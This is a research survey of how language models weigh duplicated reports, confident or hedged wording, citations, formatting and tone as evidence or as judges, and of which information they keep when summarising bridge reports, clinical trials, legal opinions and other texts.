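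With ten identical reports, acceptance fell to 44% for Llama 3.2 and 50% for phi4, well below their rates with three. Some of phi4's drop came from answers that ran past the length limit before reaching a verdict, but excluding them raised its acceptance rate only to 61%. Gemini 2.5 Pro showed no such decline.

Gemini 2.5 Pro responded much more to wording. It accepted every claim when three reports worded it differently, though different wording doesn't prove separate reporting. When a note was added that the reports were reprints of one wire story, it accepted none. This was also wrong, because three copies should carry as much weight as one report, which it accepted 64% of the time. With the note, it rejected even true claims about invented people. Metales and colleagues conclude that the model treated the note as a warning about the claim instead of using it to count sources.

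Removing the copies before the model sees them avoids the need for a note. In a simulated stream of news, Metales and colleagues showed four models only the earliest report from each group of near-duplicates. The share of copied lies that the models accepted fell by 10 to 24 percentage points, while the share of true claims they accepted fell by at most about 4 points. The method relies on similar wording, though, and it found 92% of lightly edited reprints but none of 200 articles that a language model had reworded.

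### Newer models that know where reports came from

In *What Counts as Evidence?*, Zhang, Jiang and Lu (2026) tested 13 models, including GPT-6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.7, on invented scenarios in which observers disagreed, for example about where an object was. Messengers could pass on an observer's record without adding anything to it, and the prompt identified the record behind each message. The questions had no correct answer, so Zhang and colleagues measured how much each change in the evidence changed the models' choices.

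Qwen3.5-27B hardly responded to copies. Repeating a report moved its choices by 2.0 percentage points, and having a second speaker pass on the same record moved them by 5.7. When the second speaker had a separate record, the model's choices moved by 58.7 points, compared with 75.0 for GPT-5.4 and 42.3 for GPT-6 Sol. When origins were explicit, these models gave independent evidence far more weight than copies. They may differ from the Qwen2.5 models that followed repeated tables because their training is newer or because the information about origins was clearer. The two studies cannot separate these explanations.

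A model's response to independence also differs between parts of the benchmark. In another part, which varied the observers' track records and the quality of their evidence as well, independence moved GPT-6 Sol's choices by only 0.7 points and Claude Opus 4.7's by 55.0.

Shao and colleagues could check the size of the models' response to repetition against a correct answer. Their prompts described two sources with three reports each, gave the reliability of the reports and the correlation between them, and asked for a probability. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol were within 0.001 of the exact probability in all but three of 5,952 cases. Claude Haiku 5.5, with thinking switched off, gave three fully dependent reports the weight of 2.9 independent ones instead of 1. Starting from even odds, that weighting gives a probability of about 86%, when the correct answer is 65%. GPT-6 Luna, which ran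 without reasoning, returned the starting probability from the prompt in more than half of its answers, as if there had been no reports.

The two best models can therefore correctly count dependent evidence. This doesn't show that they can detect dependence in ordinary text, because Shao and colleagues supplied all the information needed for the calculation, and search results seldom indicate who copied whom.

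The same experiment shows the risk of a general instruction to ignore repetition. Shao and colleagues told the models to use only the earliest report from each source. When the reports were fully dependent, Haiku's typical error fell from about 18 percentage points to 3. But when the reports shared a source label and their errors were independent, Opus followed the instruction perfectly and its typical error rose from almost nothing to about 21 points.

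## Confident wording, references and tone

A council press release might state that the bridge is "certainly safe" and cite an engineering standard, while the inspector writes that the crack "appears" to have reached 11 millimetres. The two texts differ in presentation as well as in their claims. Certainty markers express how sure a writer is, and include strengtheners such as "certainly" and weakeners, or hedges, such as "perhaps". Signs of authority include references, quotations, statistics and an expert's name. Format is the layout, such as prose, bullet points or a table. Researchers often treat all three as style, but models respond to them differently. In a 2024 test, most judge models marked answers down for hedging but did not reward confidence. Judges from 2026 mark answers down for invented references, and judges in several tests favoured tidy formatting.

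### Web pages on contested questions

Wan, Wallace and Klein (2024), in *What Evidence Do Language Models Find Convincing?*, used real web pages to study what language models believe. They had GPT-4 write yes-or-no questions on which sources disagree, such as whether aspartame is linked to cancer, and searched Google for pages on each side. From each page they took the passage closest to the question. The set for LLaMA-2 Chat had 238 questions and 2,208 passages, averaging 365 words each.

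The model read one passage supporting "yes" and one supporting "no" and had to answer from these alone. A passage's win rate is the share of its pairings in which the model gave the answer it supported. The model saw each passage paired with at least five opposing passages, in both orders.

Wan and colleagues first compared win rates with properties of the original passages. Readability and the number of different words did not predict win rates. The passage's similarity in meaning to the question predicted them well for every model except GPT-4, for which the team had only 38 passages, compared with 242 for LLaMA-2 Chat.

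Wan and colleagues then edited the passages supporting "yes", mostly with the help of Claude Instant. Some edits changed the style by adding scientific references or an author's contact details, or by making the text more confident, technical or objective. Others made the passage more relevant, such as by adding keywords or by opening with "The following text is about the question:" and the question itself. As a control, they added "Thanks for reading!" to the end. Compared with the control, the style edits left the win rate about the same or lowered it, while the relevance edits raised it substantially.

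The references and confident tone should have helped if models simply followed style, but the result doesn't show that they followed content either. Announcing the question at the top of a passage raised its win rate without adding evidence, so that increase is an effect of apparent relevance. Other relevance edits are harder to interpret. One added a sentence that stated the answer outright, such as the claim that producing a bottle of water uses more water than the bottle holds. Because that sentence adds a new claim, a model that must answer from two texts has some reason to use it.

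The references are also a weak test of how authority affects a model's judgment. Claude Instant probably invented them, since it received only the passage and an instruction to include scientific sources. A model that ignored them may have correctly recognized that they were unreliable.

Triedman and Shmatikov (2025) object in *MILLSTONE* that the questions in this experiment were not neutral, because their phrasing can push a model towards one answer. This could distort the win rates, but it is less likely to explain the difference between style and relevance edits, since the question stayed the same before and after each edit.

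Triedman and Shmatikov's benchmark has neutral questions on 107 controversial issues and arguments written by people. They gave nine models no arguments, balanced arguments, three arguments for one side and one for the other, or arguments for one side only. All nine changed their stance on many issues as the balance changed. Triedman and Shmatikov conclude that an authoritative source can easily sway a model, but they didn't compare authoritative arguments with the same arguments from weaker sources, so the experiment shows that models respond to arguments but not how much the authority contributed.

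Wan and colleagues also asked models to rate the credibility of single passages from 1 to 5. The ratings had little relation to the win rates, so a model's own ratings were a poor guide to which passages changed its answer.

### Hedged and confident answers

A judge model grades an answer instead of using it as evidence. *Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* (2024) introduced EMBER, a benchmark that varies only the certainty markers. GPT-4o inserted the markers into answers, drawing on the 20 strengtheners and 20 weakeners that language models use most often and using the more common ones more frequently. People then checked whether the answers were correct and made the wording more natural.

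The first part of EMBER has 2,000 answers to factual questions. The judge saw the question, a reference answer and the answer to be graded, and had to call it correct or incorrect. These are the percentages of GPT-4's 844 correct answers that each judge accepted:

| Judge | No marker | Strengthener | Weakener |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 95.0 | 90.1 | 47.8 |
| Llama-3-70B | 94.8 | 94.4 | 91.8 |
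| GPT-3.5-turbo | 82.6 | 77.9 | 77.4 |
| GPT-4-turbo | 86.5 | 86.5 | 88.5 |
| GPT-4o | 92.7 | 91.2 | 73.7 |

Hedging led the judge Llama-3-8B to reject almost half of the correct answers, even though it was given the reference answer. Strengtheners also led several judges to reject some correct answers. Only GPT-4-turbo accepted slightly more answers when they contained a hedge.

The same tendency made judges look better on wrong answers. Llama-3-8B accepted 53% of GPT-4's incorrect answers when they had no marker, 38% with a strengthener and 13% with a weakener. The markers made it reject more of both the correct and incorrect answers without making it better at detecting errors, so overall accuracy could hide the effect.

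The second part has 823 pairs of answers to an instruction, one correct and one incorrect. The researchers tested all nine combinations of markers, in both orders. The judges chose the correct answer in these percentages of pairs:

| Judge | Neither has a marker | Correct answer confident, wrong one plain | Correct answer hedged, wrong one confident | Correct answer hedged, wrong one plain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
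| Llama-3-8B | 77.0 | 67.4 | 52.2 | 46.8 |
| Llama-3-70B | 88.5 | 83.3 | 75.8 | 72.0 |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 77.3 | 70.4 | 63.4 | 58.0 |
| GPT-4-turbo | 92.9 | 89.8 | 88.8 | 86.3 |
| GPT-4o | 93.3 | 90.9 | 90.3 | 88.3 |

Adding confident wording to the correct answer made all five judges less likely to choose it. A hedged correct answer did better against a confidently worded wrong answer than against a plainly worded one. The judges ranked plain wording first, confident wording second and hedged wording last.

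Some of the penalty may come from the wording of the insertions. One published example reads "5 seconds is very confidently the same as 5,000 milliseconds", which few people would write. Some weakeners also express more than doubt. An answer that opens with "I cannot provide a definitive answer" and then names an actor could look like a refusal to a judge. But human graders were almost equally accurate with and without the insertions. Nine annotators graded 100 answers, three people for each version, and their accuracy was 87.3% for both plain and confident answers and 87.0% for hedged ones.

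More capable judges were generally less sensitive. In the first table, the loss from hedging fell from 47 points for Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters to 3 points for the 70-billion-parameter version. GPT-4o is an exception. It was the most robust judge in the paired test, but it lost 19 points on GPT-4's hedged answers. It lost only 6.6 points on answers by Microsoft's New Bing chatbot, so a judge's sensitivity depends on the task and the answers as well as its capability.

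The penalty was large enough to reverse a comparison between models. With Llama-3-70B as the judge, GPT-4o beat GPT-3.5-turbo in 58.6% of comparisons. GPT-4o won 22.8% after the researchers added weakeners to its answers. Training a model to admit uncertainty could therefore lower its score even if its answers stayed as accurate.

### Confidence, references and tone in newer tests

Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges*, measured confident wording, references and formatting separately on the same judges. They started with pairs of answers for which people had recorded a preference. Gemini 2.0 Flash then added the cue to the worse answer and weakened or removed it in the better one. Gemini 2.5 Pro checked the edited pairs, and the researchers dropped those in which the better answer no longer seemed better. The table gives the percentage of originally correct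 verdicts that became wrong:

| Judge | Confident wording | References | Formatting |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 35.3 | 28.2 | 41.1 |
| Qwen3-8B | 17.7 | 12.9 | 22.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 11.6 | 10.6 | 17.6 |
| o4-mini | 10.3 | 5.6 | 13.7 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 5.9 | 3.1 | 22.1 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B (reward model) | 6.3 | 3.6 | 20.4 |

Confident wording affected the stronger judges much less than it affected GPT-3.5-Turbo. Formatting had the largest effect on every judge in the table, which agrees with the strong preference for headings and bullet points that Soumik found.

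Fine-tuning for grading did not protect Prometheus-7B, which changed 68.4% of its correct verdicts when an edit made the worse answer sound more confident. Accuracy on unedited pairs was also a poor guide to how well a model resisted the edit. The reward model Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct-RM-RB2 was right on 84.1% of the unedited pairs for this cue, close to Skywork's 86.0%, but the edit overturned 20.7% of its correct verdicts, compared with 6.3% of Skywork's.

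The small figures may overstate the bias of the best judges. Across all twelve cues in the benchmark, Claude 3.7 Sonnet changed 384 verdicts from right to wrong and 291 from wrong to right, which suggests that many of the changes came from unstable verdicts on close pairs. The benchmark also can't detect a penalty for confident wording. It always adds the cue to the worse answer, so a judge that disliked strengtheners, as most judges in EMBER did, would look robust.

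Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026), in *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, avoided this problem for references by putting them on either answer. They used 150 questions with a better and a worse answer. GPT-4 Turbo invented a book, a web address and a quotation as sources for each answer, and the researchers added one at a time. The table shows how much the share of verdicts for the answer with the citation changed, in percentage points:

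| Judge | Citation on worse answer | Citation on better answer |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | +12 | +6 |
| GPT-4o | −13 | −14 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | −36 | −32 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | −19 | −36 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | −22 | −36 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | −14 | −39 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | −22 | −38 |

A fake citation made GPT-3.5 Turbo more likely to choose an answer, but made every later judge less likely to. If only the worse answer had carried the citation, the later judges would have seemed to improve, because avoiding the citation would have led them to the better answer.

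This reaction may be sound, since a judge that recognises a fabricated source has found a fault in the content. For example, in an answer to a simple question about birds leaving the nest, one invented quotation has Nelson Mandela comment on the last step in a bird's development. Only a test with genuine, relevant references could show whether the judges penalise citations in general.

Labels that credit an answer to someone have had the opposite effect on judges, possibly because a bare label gives them nothing to check, whereas an invented citation can look implausible. In *The Silent Judge* (2025), judges favoured answers labelled "expert", followed by "human", "LLM" and "unknown". Swapping the human and LLM labels on pairs of creative texts shifted GPT-4o's verdicts by 16 points and a Gemini model's by 22. The labels never appeared in the judges' explanations, which referred instead to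 clarity, fluency and completeness, so reading the explanations would not have revealed the labels' effect.

Emotional tone had an even larger effect than citations. Lukassen and colleagues used pairs of answers to mathematics and science questions in which both answers were meant to be correct but one was clearer. GPT-4 Turbo had rewritten the answers in a cheerful, sad, angry or fearful tone. When the clearer answer had such a tone, its share of verdicts fell by 55 to 77 points among the five judges from 2026, compared with 16 points for GPT-3.5 Turbo, the oldest judge. The rewriting may also have made the answers less clear, and a user may reasonably prefer an answer that doesn't open with an insult.

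The study also covered eight typed decision models, which return a probability for each option instead of writing a verdict. With most cues, 3% of verdicts with a probability above 90% changed, compared with 30% of those below 60%. An emotional tone or a citation on the better answer overturned even confident verdicts. A judge's confidence therefore helps predict the effects of some cues, but not of these two.

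Lukassen and colleagues did not vary certainty markers, so their results cannot show whether the 2026 judges still penalise hedging. The newer tests of signs of authority do support EMBER's broader lesson that a cue meant to make an answer sound more trustworthy can also count against it.

### Prose against tables

Judges like headings and bullet points, but structure can be a disadvantage when models decide which source to believe. In *Format as a Prior*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025) took 12,000 pairs of conflicting claims, each with a supporting text, and had GPT-4o-mini convert some of the texts into tables, Wikipedia-style infoboxes or knowledge graphs, which list facts as triples such as a film, the relation "director" and a name. The researchers randomised the order of the sources and removed questions that a model could already answer from memory.

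The ten models, most of them open models with 7 to 32 billion parameters, often left out one side's claim. When the sources had different formats, 3% to 24% of responses mentioned both claims, compared with 28% to 53% when the formats were the same. Larger models did not do consistently better.

When a response took one side, it usually favoured prose. In a test with nearly identical content in both formats, responses that took a side favoured the structured source 39.8% of the time when it was a table, 33.6% when it was a knowledge graph and 23.5% when it was an infobox. In the bridge report, a model might therefore use a paragraph's figure of 4 millimetres for the crack instead of a table's figure of 11.

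Models also favoured structured sources with more entries, for example twelve facts over four. This may be a content effect, since a fuller source gives more support. Liu, Xu and colleagues separated layout from content more clearly by replacing brackets, colons and separators with random characters or blanks while keeping the facts. Models then favoured the damaged source less. In practice, broken layout can be a sign of unreliable data, but it can also result from a program copying a table badly from a web page, which does not make the facts in the table less true.

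The researchers then forced three models to give the two sources equal attention. The models mentioned both claims more often, but their preferences between formats hardly changed. Before the intervention, 82% of their one-sided responses had favored the source that received less attention. Attention seems to affect whether a source appears in the answer more than which source the answer favors.

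### Rewriting pages for AI answers

Website owners have a commercial reason to learn which cues work. Generative engine optimisation is the practice of editing a page so that AI search tools cite it more often or more prominently. It concerns selection, because the outcome is how much space an answer gives to a source. *What Generative Search Engines Like and How to Optimize Web Content Cooperatively* (2025) describes a standard measure that combines the number of words in the sentences that cite a page with the position of those sentences in the answer.

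According to *Humanity's Last Choice* (2026), the original work by Aggarwal and colleagues tested strategies that included authoritative phrasing, added citations and more fluent writing. These are different kinds of change:

- Authoritative phrasing and greater fluency change only the tone or style.
- A statistic or an informative quotation adds content, if it is genuine.
- A citation adds no new fact about the subject but gives the reader something to check.

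Triedman and Shmatikov report that statistics and quotations were highly effective in the original work, while references had a weak effect in the experiment by Wan and colleagues. The results are compatible because the studies measured different things. The original work measured visibility, which counts what an AI tool repeats, and a new statistic gives the tool something specific to repeat. Wan and colleagues measured which side the model took, and a reference doesn't strengthen a page's argument unless the reference contains evidence.

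In a later paper, *Think Before Writing*, Liu and Xu (2026) adjusted the structure, content and language of whole pages and tested them on three AI answer engines. They also found that properties of a document's content influenced citation more than isolated word changes did. Content in this sense is not the same as importance, since a page can be full of specific facts that matter little to the person asking.

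Most such experiments edit pages within a fixed set of sources that the tool has already retrieved, but in actual use a page must first be retrieved. *What Drives AI Citations?* (2026) examined the citations of working AI search tools and found that, among pages of the same website, question-and-answer blocks, author boxes and machine-readable labels were not associated with more citations. Among pages with the same search rank, those with such features received slightly fewer citations. The model's existing knowledge mattered more. The tools included 67% of the brands that the model already associated with a topic in their own searches, compared with 11% of other brands. These are correlations, and the researchers could not analyse about a third of the cited pages, but they suggest that an edit that works within a fixed set of sources may achieve little if the tool never retrieves the page.

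### When confidence is evidence

Confident wording deserves weight if the writer uses it more often for true claims than for false ones. The rule that gave the value of a second report also gives the value of a word:

value of "certainly" = P(writer uses it if the claim is true) / P(writer uses it if the claim is false)

If an engineer writes "certainly" in 60% of true claims and 20% of false ones, the word triples the odds that a claim is true, as much as an independent report did in the earlier example. Its absence halves the odds, because the engineer omits it from 40% of true claims and 80% of false ones. If a press officer writes "certainly" in 60% of both, the word doesn't change the odds. A reader who can check the claim also has little use for the word. The judge in EMBER's first test had a reference answer, so the penalty for hedging was an error.

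Much of the text that models read and grade now comes from other models, so the value of its certainty markers depends on how models use them. In *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, Liu and Cohan (2026) tested 13 models on 11 sets of questions to see whether each model used a given marker consistently. They did not assume that "probably" means the same to a model as to a person.

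To estimate a model's internal confidence in a sentence, they had it answer the same question several more times and counted how many of the new answers contradicted the sentence:

confidence = 1 − contradicting answers / all new answers

They then averaged this confidence over every sentence with the same marker. For example, a model might write "I think" in two sentences. If two of ten new answers contradict the first sentence and four of ten contradict the second, the confidences are 0.8 and 0.6, so "I think" has a value of 0.7 for that model.

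These values were fairly stable within one set of questions. Values calculated from half of the data differed from the model's confidence in new sentences by 0.08 to 0.16 on average. Across different sets, the difference was 0.12 to 0.29. For GPT-5, it rose from 0.11 within a set to 0.26 across sets. "Probably" may therefore indicate a different level of confidence in an answer about history than in one about mathematics.

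Gemini 3.1 Pro seemed to do best, with errors of 0.08 and 0.12. But its markers all had similar values, with a typical spread of only 8% of their average, so they can be consistent without giving the reader much information.

Most models ranked their confidence markers in a similar order across tasks, with an average correlation of 0.83 for GPT-5 and 0.86 for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Much of this agreement came from counting the absence of a hedge as a marker. Without that marker, the correlation fell from 0.86 to 0.39 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and from 0.88 to 0.27 for Qwen3-32B. A reader can therefore learn something from whether these models hedge, but little from which hedge they use, such as "perhaps" or "probably".

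Liu and Cohan's study measures whether a model would give the same answer again, regardless of whether the answer is true, so a model that repeats the same mistake every time counts as fully confident. Their results therefore limit how far a judge should trust certainty markers in a model's answer, since even a marker that tracked internal confidence perfectly could accompany an error.

A marker of confidence or doubt, calibrated or not, is about how likely a claim is to be true, which is only part of what makes the claim important. If the inspector writes that the crack "may" have reached the core of the girder, the hedge signals a lower probability of failure, but a failure would be just as serious. An official would want to know about a one-in-five chance of the girder failing before a definite fact about paint. A summariser that penalised hedging as the judges did would leave out the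 warning and keep the fact about paint.

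## What a model keeps when its summary must be short

A model summarising a forty-page bridge report in fifty words has to leave out nearly everything. Its choices are evidence of its observed salience, or what it treats as important, while its ratings of importance give its stated salience. Models have fairly stable priorities when they summarise, but their ratings match those priorities only loosely, and experts often disagree about what the priorities should be. Where information appears in the source also affects whether a model keeps it, though the size of this effect varies a great deal with the model and the material.

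### How a content salience map works

In *Behavioral Analysis of Information Salience in Large Language Models*, Trienes and colleagues started from the idea that a model with less and less space should drop the least important information first. They had 13 models summarise each document in up to 10, 20, 50, 100 and 200 words, five times at each length. They then traced what survived:

1. GPT-4o read summaries of different lengths and wrote questions that most documents of the same kind would answer, such as "What was the main intervention used in the study?" for clinical trials.
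2. A clustering program grouped questions with the same meaning. The researchers merged the remaining overlaps by hand, which left between 10 and 21 questions for each kind of document.
3. Llama 3.1 8B answered each question from the full document and split the answer into single claims.
4. A small model called MiniCheck decided whether each summary supported each claim. This is an entailment check.

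The score of a question t in a summary s is the share of its claims that the summary supports:

answerability(t, s) = (1 / |Aₜ|) · Σ e(a, s)

Aₜ is the set of claims in the reference answer, and e(a, s) is 1 if the summary supports claim a and 0 otherwise. The content salience map is a table of these scores, with a row for each question and a column for each summary length.

Take the bridge report and suppose a model's ten-word summary reads "Inspection finds flaking paint and blocked drains on the bridge." At twenty words it adds that the flaking affects the railings and that a weld in the main girder has a crack. At fifty words it also gives the crack's length this year and last year. The reference answer has two claims about the paint (it is flaking, and the railings are affected), one about the drains and three about the crack (it exists, it is 11 millimetres long, and it was 4 millimetres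 long last year). The map is then:

| Question | 10 words | 20 words | 50 words |
|---|---|---|---|
| What condition is the paint in? | 0.50 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| What condition are the drains in? | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| What structural defects are there? | 0.00 | 0.33 | 1.00 |

For this model the crack has the lowest observed salience of the three subjects, although the fifty-word summary covers it fully.

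A map for a whole genre averages the scores for each question over the documents that answer it. If the ten-word summary of a second bridge report supports one of two structural claims, it scores 0.5. Averaged with the first report's 0, the score for structural defects at that length is (0 + 0.5) / 2 = 0.25. A third report that mentions no structural defect does not count toward the average, so a topic that few documents contain can still have a high score.

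The method requires models to keep to the requested length and build longer summaries by adding to shorter ones. The newer models mostly did both, although all of them tended to write less than requested. OLMo could not follow the length instructions, so its map is less reliable.

### What the models kept

Trienes and colleagues chose four kinds of text that people seldom summarise, so that the models would have few summaries from training to imitate: abstracts of clinical trials, related-work sections of papers on language processing, discussion sections of astrophysics papers, and meeting transcripts.

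Models prioritized some kinds of information over others. In the clinical trials, the study's focus and the condition being treated scored well even in ten-word summaries. The study design and the statistical significance of the results appeared mainly in summaries of 100 words or more.

How common a topic was in a genre did not predict its priority in the summaries. Only 40% of the trial abstracts discussed biological markers and 26% discussed adverse effects, but the summaries regularly included these topics when they occurred. This is compatible with the repetition effect, which depends on how many times a claim appears in the model's input rather than how many documents contain a topic.

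A model ranked the questions almost identically across repeated runs, with an average correlation of 0.98. But a baseline that filled the same space with randomly chosen sentences reached 0.92, so most of this stability comes from averaging over many documents. Some answers are short or overlap with other parts of the text, so any summary is likely to support them. Agreement on single claims, a stricter test, was about 0.80 between two runs of the same model for the clinical trials and 0.75 for the other texts, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The broad priorities are therefore stable, but the choice of details varies somewhat between runs.

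Models did not consistently agree more with models from their own family than with others. Larger and newer models agreed more with GPT-4o-mini, which suggests that priorities become more similar as models improve, though those priorities may not be the right ones.

### Ratings against selections

To measure stated salience, Trienes and colleagues gave each model the list of questions for a genre and asked for ratings from 1 ("I would exclude this information from a summary") to 5. They repeated this five times with the questions in a new order each time. Eighteen experts rated the same questions under nearly the same instructions: three physicians for the clinical trials and five people for each of the other genres. The table shows the correlations, averaged over the genres:

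| Model | Ratings in different runs | Ratings and own selections | Ratings and experts | Selections and experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo | 0.20 | 0.12 | 0.16 | 0.26 |
| Mixtral | 0.54 | 0.37 | 0.41 | 0.32 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.37 | 0.36 | 0.31 | 0.34 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.71 | 0.47 | 0.47 | 0.35 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.73 | 0.56 | 0.51 | 0.34 |
| GPT-4o | 0.76 | 0.50 | 0.53 | 0.25 |
| Average of all models | 0.45 | 0.33 | 0.32 | 0.24 |
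| Random baseline | −0.05 | 0.02 | 0.06 | 0.22 |

Part of the gap between ratings and selections is noise, because the ratings change from run to run. If the noise is random, the highest correlation that two measures can reach is the square root of the product of their reliabilities. For GPT-4o this limit is √(0.76 × 0.98) = 0.86. Dividing the actual correlation of 0.50 by the limit gives an estimate of about 0.58 for the correlation without noise. The same calculation with the averages gives 0.50. Even perfectly steady ratings would therefore be a poor guide to what a model keeps in its summaries. Llama-3.1-70B was similarly poor at naming the document that had decided its answer.

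The two measures also differ because the model has only a list of general questions when it rates importance, but a particular document when it summarises. A model might rate adverse effects as moderately important in general and still be right to put them first in the summary of a trial that ended because patients were harmed. Averaging over documents removes much, but not all, of this difference.

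Some mismatches are large. With selections rescaled from 1 to 5, the question about significant statistical results scored 2.5 in the summaries and 4.0 in the model's ratings, while all three physicians gave it 5. The question about implications and future recommendations scored 4.6 in the summaries and 3.6 in the ratings, while the physicians averaged 2.0. One physician wrote that drawing implications was the reader's job. In both cases, the model's rating was closer to the physicians' ratings than its summaries were.

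### What expert disagreement implies

A correlation of 0.24 between selections and expert ratings seems low, but the experts did not agree closely with one another either. Trienes and colleagues found these averages in the four genres:

| Kind of text | Words per document | Experts with one another | Models' ratings with experts | Models' selections with experts | Random selection with experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
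| Meetings | 10,837 | 0.60 | 0.45 | 0.31 | 0.16 |
| Clinical trials | 290 | 0.46 | 0.33 | 0.25 | 0.31 |
| Related work | 459 | 0.26 | 0.24 | 0.21 | 0.30 |
| Astrophysics | 703 | 0.16 | 0.27 | 0.22 | 0.11 |

Suppose each expert's rating combines a judgment that all the experts share with a personal part that differs at random. A model that knew the shared judgment perfectly would still miss the personal parts, and its average correlation with single experts could not exceed

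ceiling = √(correlation between experts)

The estimated ceiling on a model's correlation with the experts is 0.77 for meetings, 0.68 for clinical trials, 0.51 for related work and only 0.40 for astrophysics. GPT-4o's ratings had a correlation of 0.44 with the astrophysicists, slightly above the ceiling, which can happen with five experts and 13 questions. In all four genres, GPT-4o's ratings agreed with the experts more than the experts agreed among themselves. Because the ceiling in astrophysics is so low, a low correlation there is weak evidence against a model. A low correlation in meetings would be stronger evidence, since those experts shared a view.

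The selection scores need to be read differently because they come from the 200-word summaries. That length is more than two-thirds of an average trial abstract but less than 2% of an average meeting. A summary that can keep most of the text is weak evidence of what a model prioritizes, and on the clinical trials random selection matched the physicians slightly better than the models did. On meetings, Mixtral, GPT-4o-mini and the two Llama 3.1 models scored between 0.51 and 0.59, compared with 0.16 for random selection, so some models can evidently choose much as experts do when they have to leave out nearly everything.

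Experts can also disagree because they have different readers in mind. Five astrophysicists rated a question about the broader context of a study. Two gave it the lowest score, reasoning that expert readers would supply the context themselves, while another gave it 4. In Peyrard's terms, the raters assumed different background knowledge K. Averaging their ratings would suit neither kind of reader, so stating the purpose would help more than adding raters.

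When no purpose is given, researchers can count how many people include a piece of information in independently written summaries. Zeldes, Conhaim and Levine (2026) took this approach in *Not Worth Mentioning?*, building on Nenkova and Passonneau (2004). Ai, Thronson and colleagues (2026) extended it in *The Sum of All Summaries* to texts from 16 genres, including fiction, court transcripts and podcasts. Each clause's score is the number of summaries, out of five, that draw on it.

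They also asked GPT-5.6-terra and Claude Sonnet 5 directly for the most important clauses. The overlap between the two models' choices was 0.46 on a scale from 0 to 1, and one worked example raised it to 0.64. When the models were asked instead which clauses a given summary used, the overlap was 0.72 without an example and 0.77 with one.

The first of these figures probably overstates the disagreement about importance. The prompt did not say how many clauses to choose, and both models chose far fewer than people's summaries drew on. GPT-5.6-terra found 16% of the clauses that contributed to at least one of the five summaries, and Claude found 33%. Two models that ranked the clauses identically would overlap poorly if one stopped earlier than the other. The higher figures also come from an easier task, matching clauses to a summary, which has a definite answer because the summary's writer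 has already decided what matters.

### Importance rankings and readers' highlights

Nakayashiki and Watanabe (2026), in *Measuring Alignment With Reader Highlights Net of Position and Length*, compared models' judgments of importance with passages that people had highlighted for their own use. They used 120 web documents, each highlighted by at least 12 readers. The human standard was the sentences that most readers had marked, roughly the top 15%. GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 5 ranked all the sentences by importance, and the researchers kept the top fifth.

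Readers mark early and long sentences more often, so a program that keeps the opening of every page would seem to share their taste. To remove this advantage, Nakayashiki and Watanabe compared each marked sentence with unmarked sentences of similar length at a similar depth in the same document. GPT-5.4 kept 38.4% of the marked sentences and 19.9% of their matched neighbours. The table gives the average difference per document, in percentage points:

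| Method | Marked minus matched unmarked |
|---|---|
| Opening sentences | 0.3 |
| Luhn's word-frequency method (1958) | 8.8 |
| GPT-5.4 | 19.6 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 21.3 |

The rankings therefore reflect content as well as position and length. On the 92 documents that allowed the comparison, a single human reader scored 18.2 points at predicting what the other readers had marked, GPT-5.4 scored 18.4, and Claude Opus 5 scored 23.0.

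These results look much better for models than the 0.32 agreement between ratings and experts. The models are newer, but the tasks also differ. Here the model judges specific sentences instead of general questions about a genre, and its choices are compared with what ordinary readers marked on pages they had chosen to read. The wording of the prompt also matters. The difference was 15.8 points when the prompt asked which sentences were important to keep, and 7.4 when it asked which ones a typical reader would highlight.

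Both researchers work for Glasp, which runs a highlighting service. Highlights on such a platform are public, so the models may have seen some of them in training. If memory explained the result, both models should have done better on pages with older highlights, but only GPT-5.4 did; Claude did not. The models ranked sentences without writing summaries, so the study does not show whether they would follow the same ranking when choosing what to keep in a summary.

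### Position in legal opinions, interviews and debates

In an experiment by Kryściński and colleagues, most of the sentences that readers considered important in news articles were in the first third, so it is reasonable for a news summary to draw mainly on the opening. A summary of a court ruling that did the same could omit the reasoning that decided the case. Judging whether a summary draws too heavily on the opening therefore requires knowing where the important content usually appears in that genre.

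*ARC* (Elaraby and Litman, 2025) covers two genres: 1,049 Canadian legal opinions with summaries by legal experts, and 40 computer graphics articles in which people had marked the sentences most relevant to a summary. In the legal opinions, the sentences that state the issue, the reasons or the conclusion are scattered through long documents. They make up under 8% of the text but two-thirds of the reference summaries.

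Eight open models with 1 to 14 billion parameters summarised both collections at the length of the reference summaries. Elaraby and Litman traced each summary back to its source by finding the sentences that shared the most words with it, as Ravaut, Sun and colleagues (2023) had done in *On Context Utilization in Summarization with Large Language Models*. All eight models drew mostly on the start and end of the input, and this pattern was strongest for the legal opinions. The experts' legal summaries did not show it. In the graphics articles, most of the important sentences were near the start and end, so favouring those parts did little harm.

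The coverage results fit this explanation. By the study's measure, the best model covered 72% of the important legal content, compared with 98% for the experts' summaries. For the graphics articles, the best model covered about 80% and the human summaries 81% to 84%. Most of the losses were omissions. On the full legal collection, the models left out 28% to 47% of the facts and misstated 3% to 6%.

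Legal summaries were also less complete when the important sentences came later on average. The correlations ran from −0.14 to −0.21 on the full collection, so average position explains less than 5% of the variation in coverage. The average is a crude measure, because an opinion with its key sentences at both ends can have the same average as one with all of them in the middle. Tracing by shared words adds uncertainty too. *Attention Flows* (2026), which matches sentences in summaries of novels to chapters, found that word overlap did much worse at this than language models did.

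The models covered conclusions better than issues and reasons, even in cases where at least 80% of these sentences were in the first or last fifth of the opinion. The models seem to favour conclusions for their role in the opinion as well as their position.

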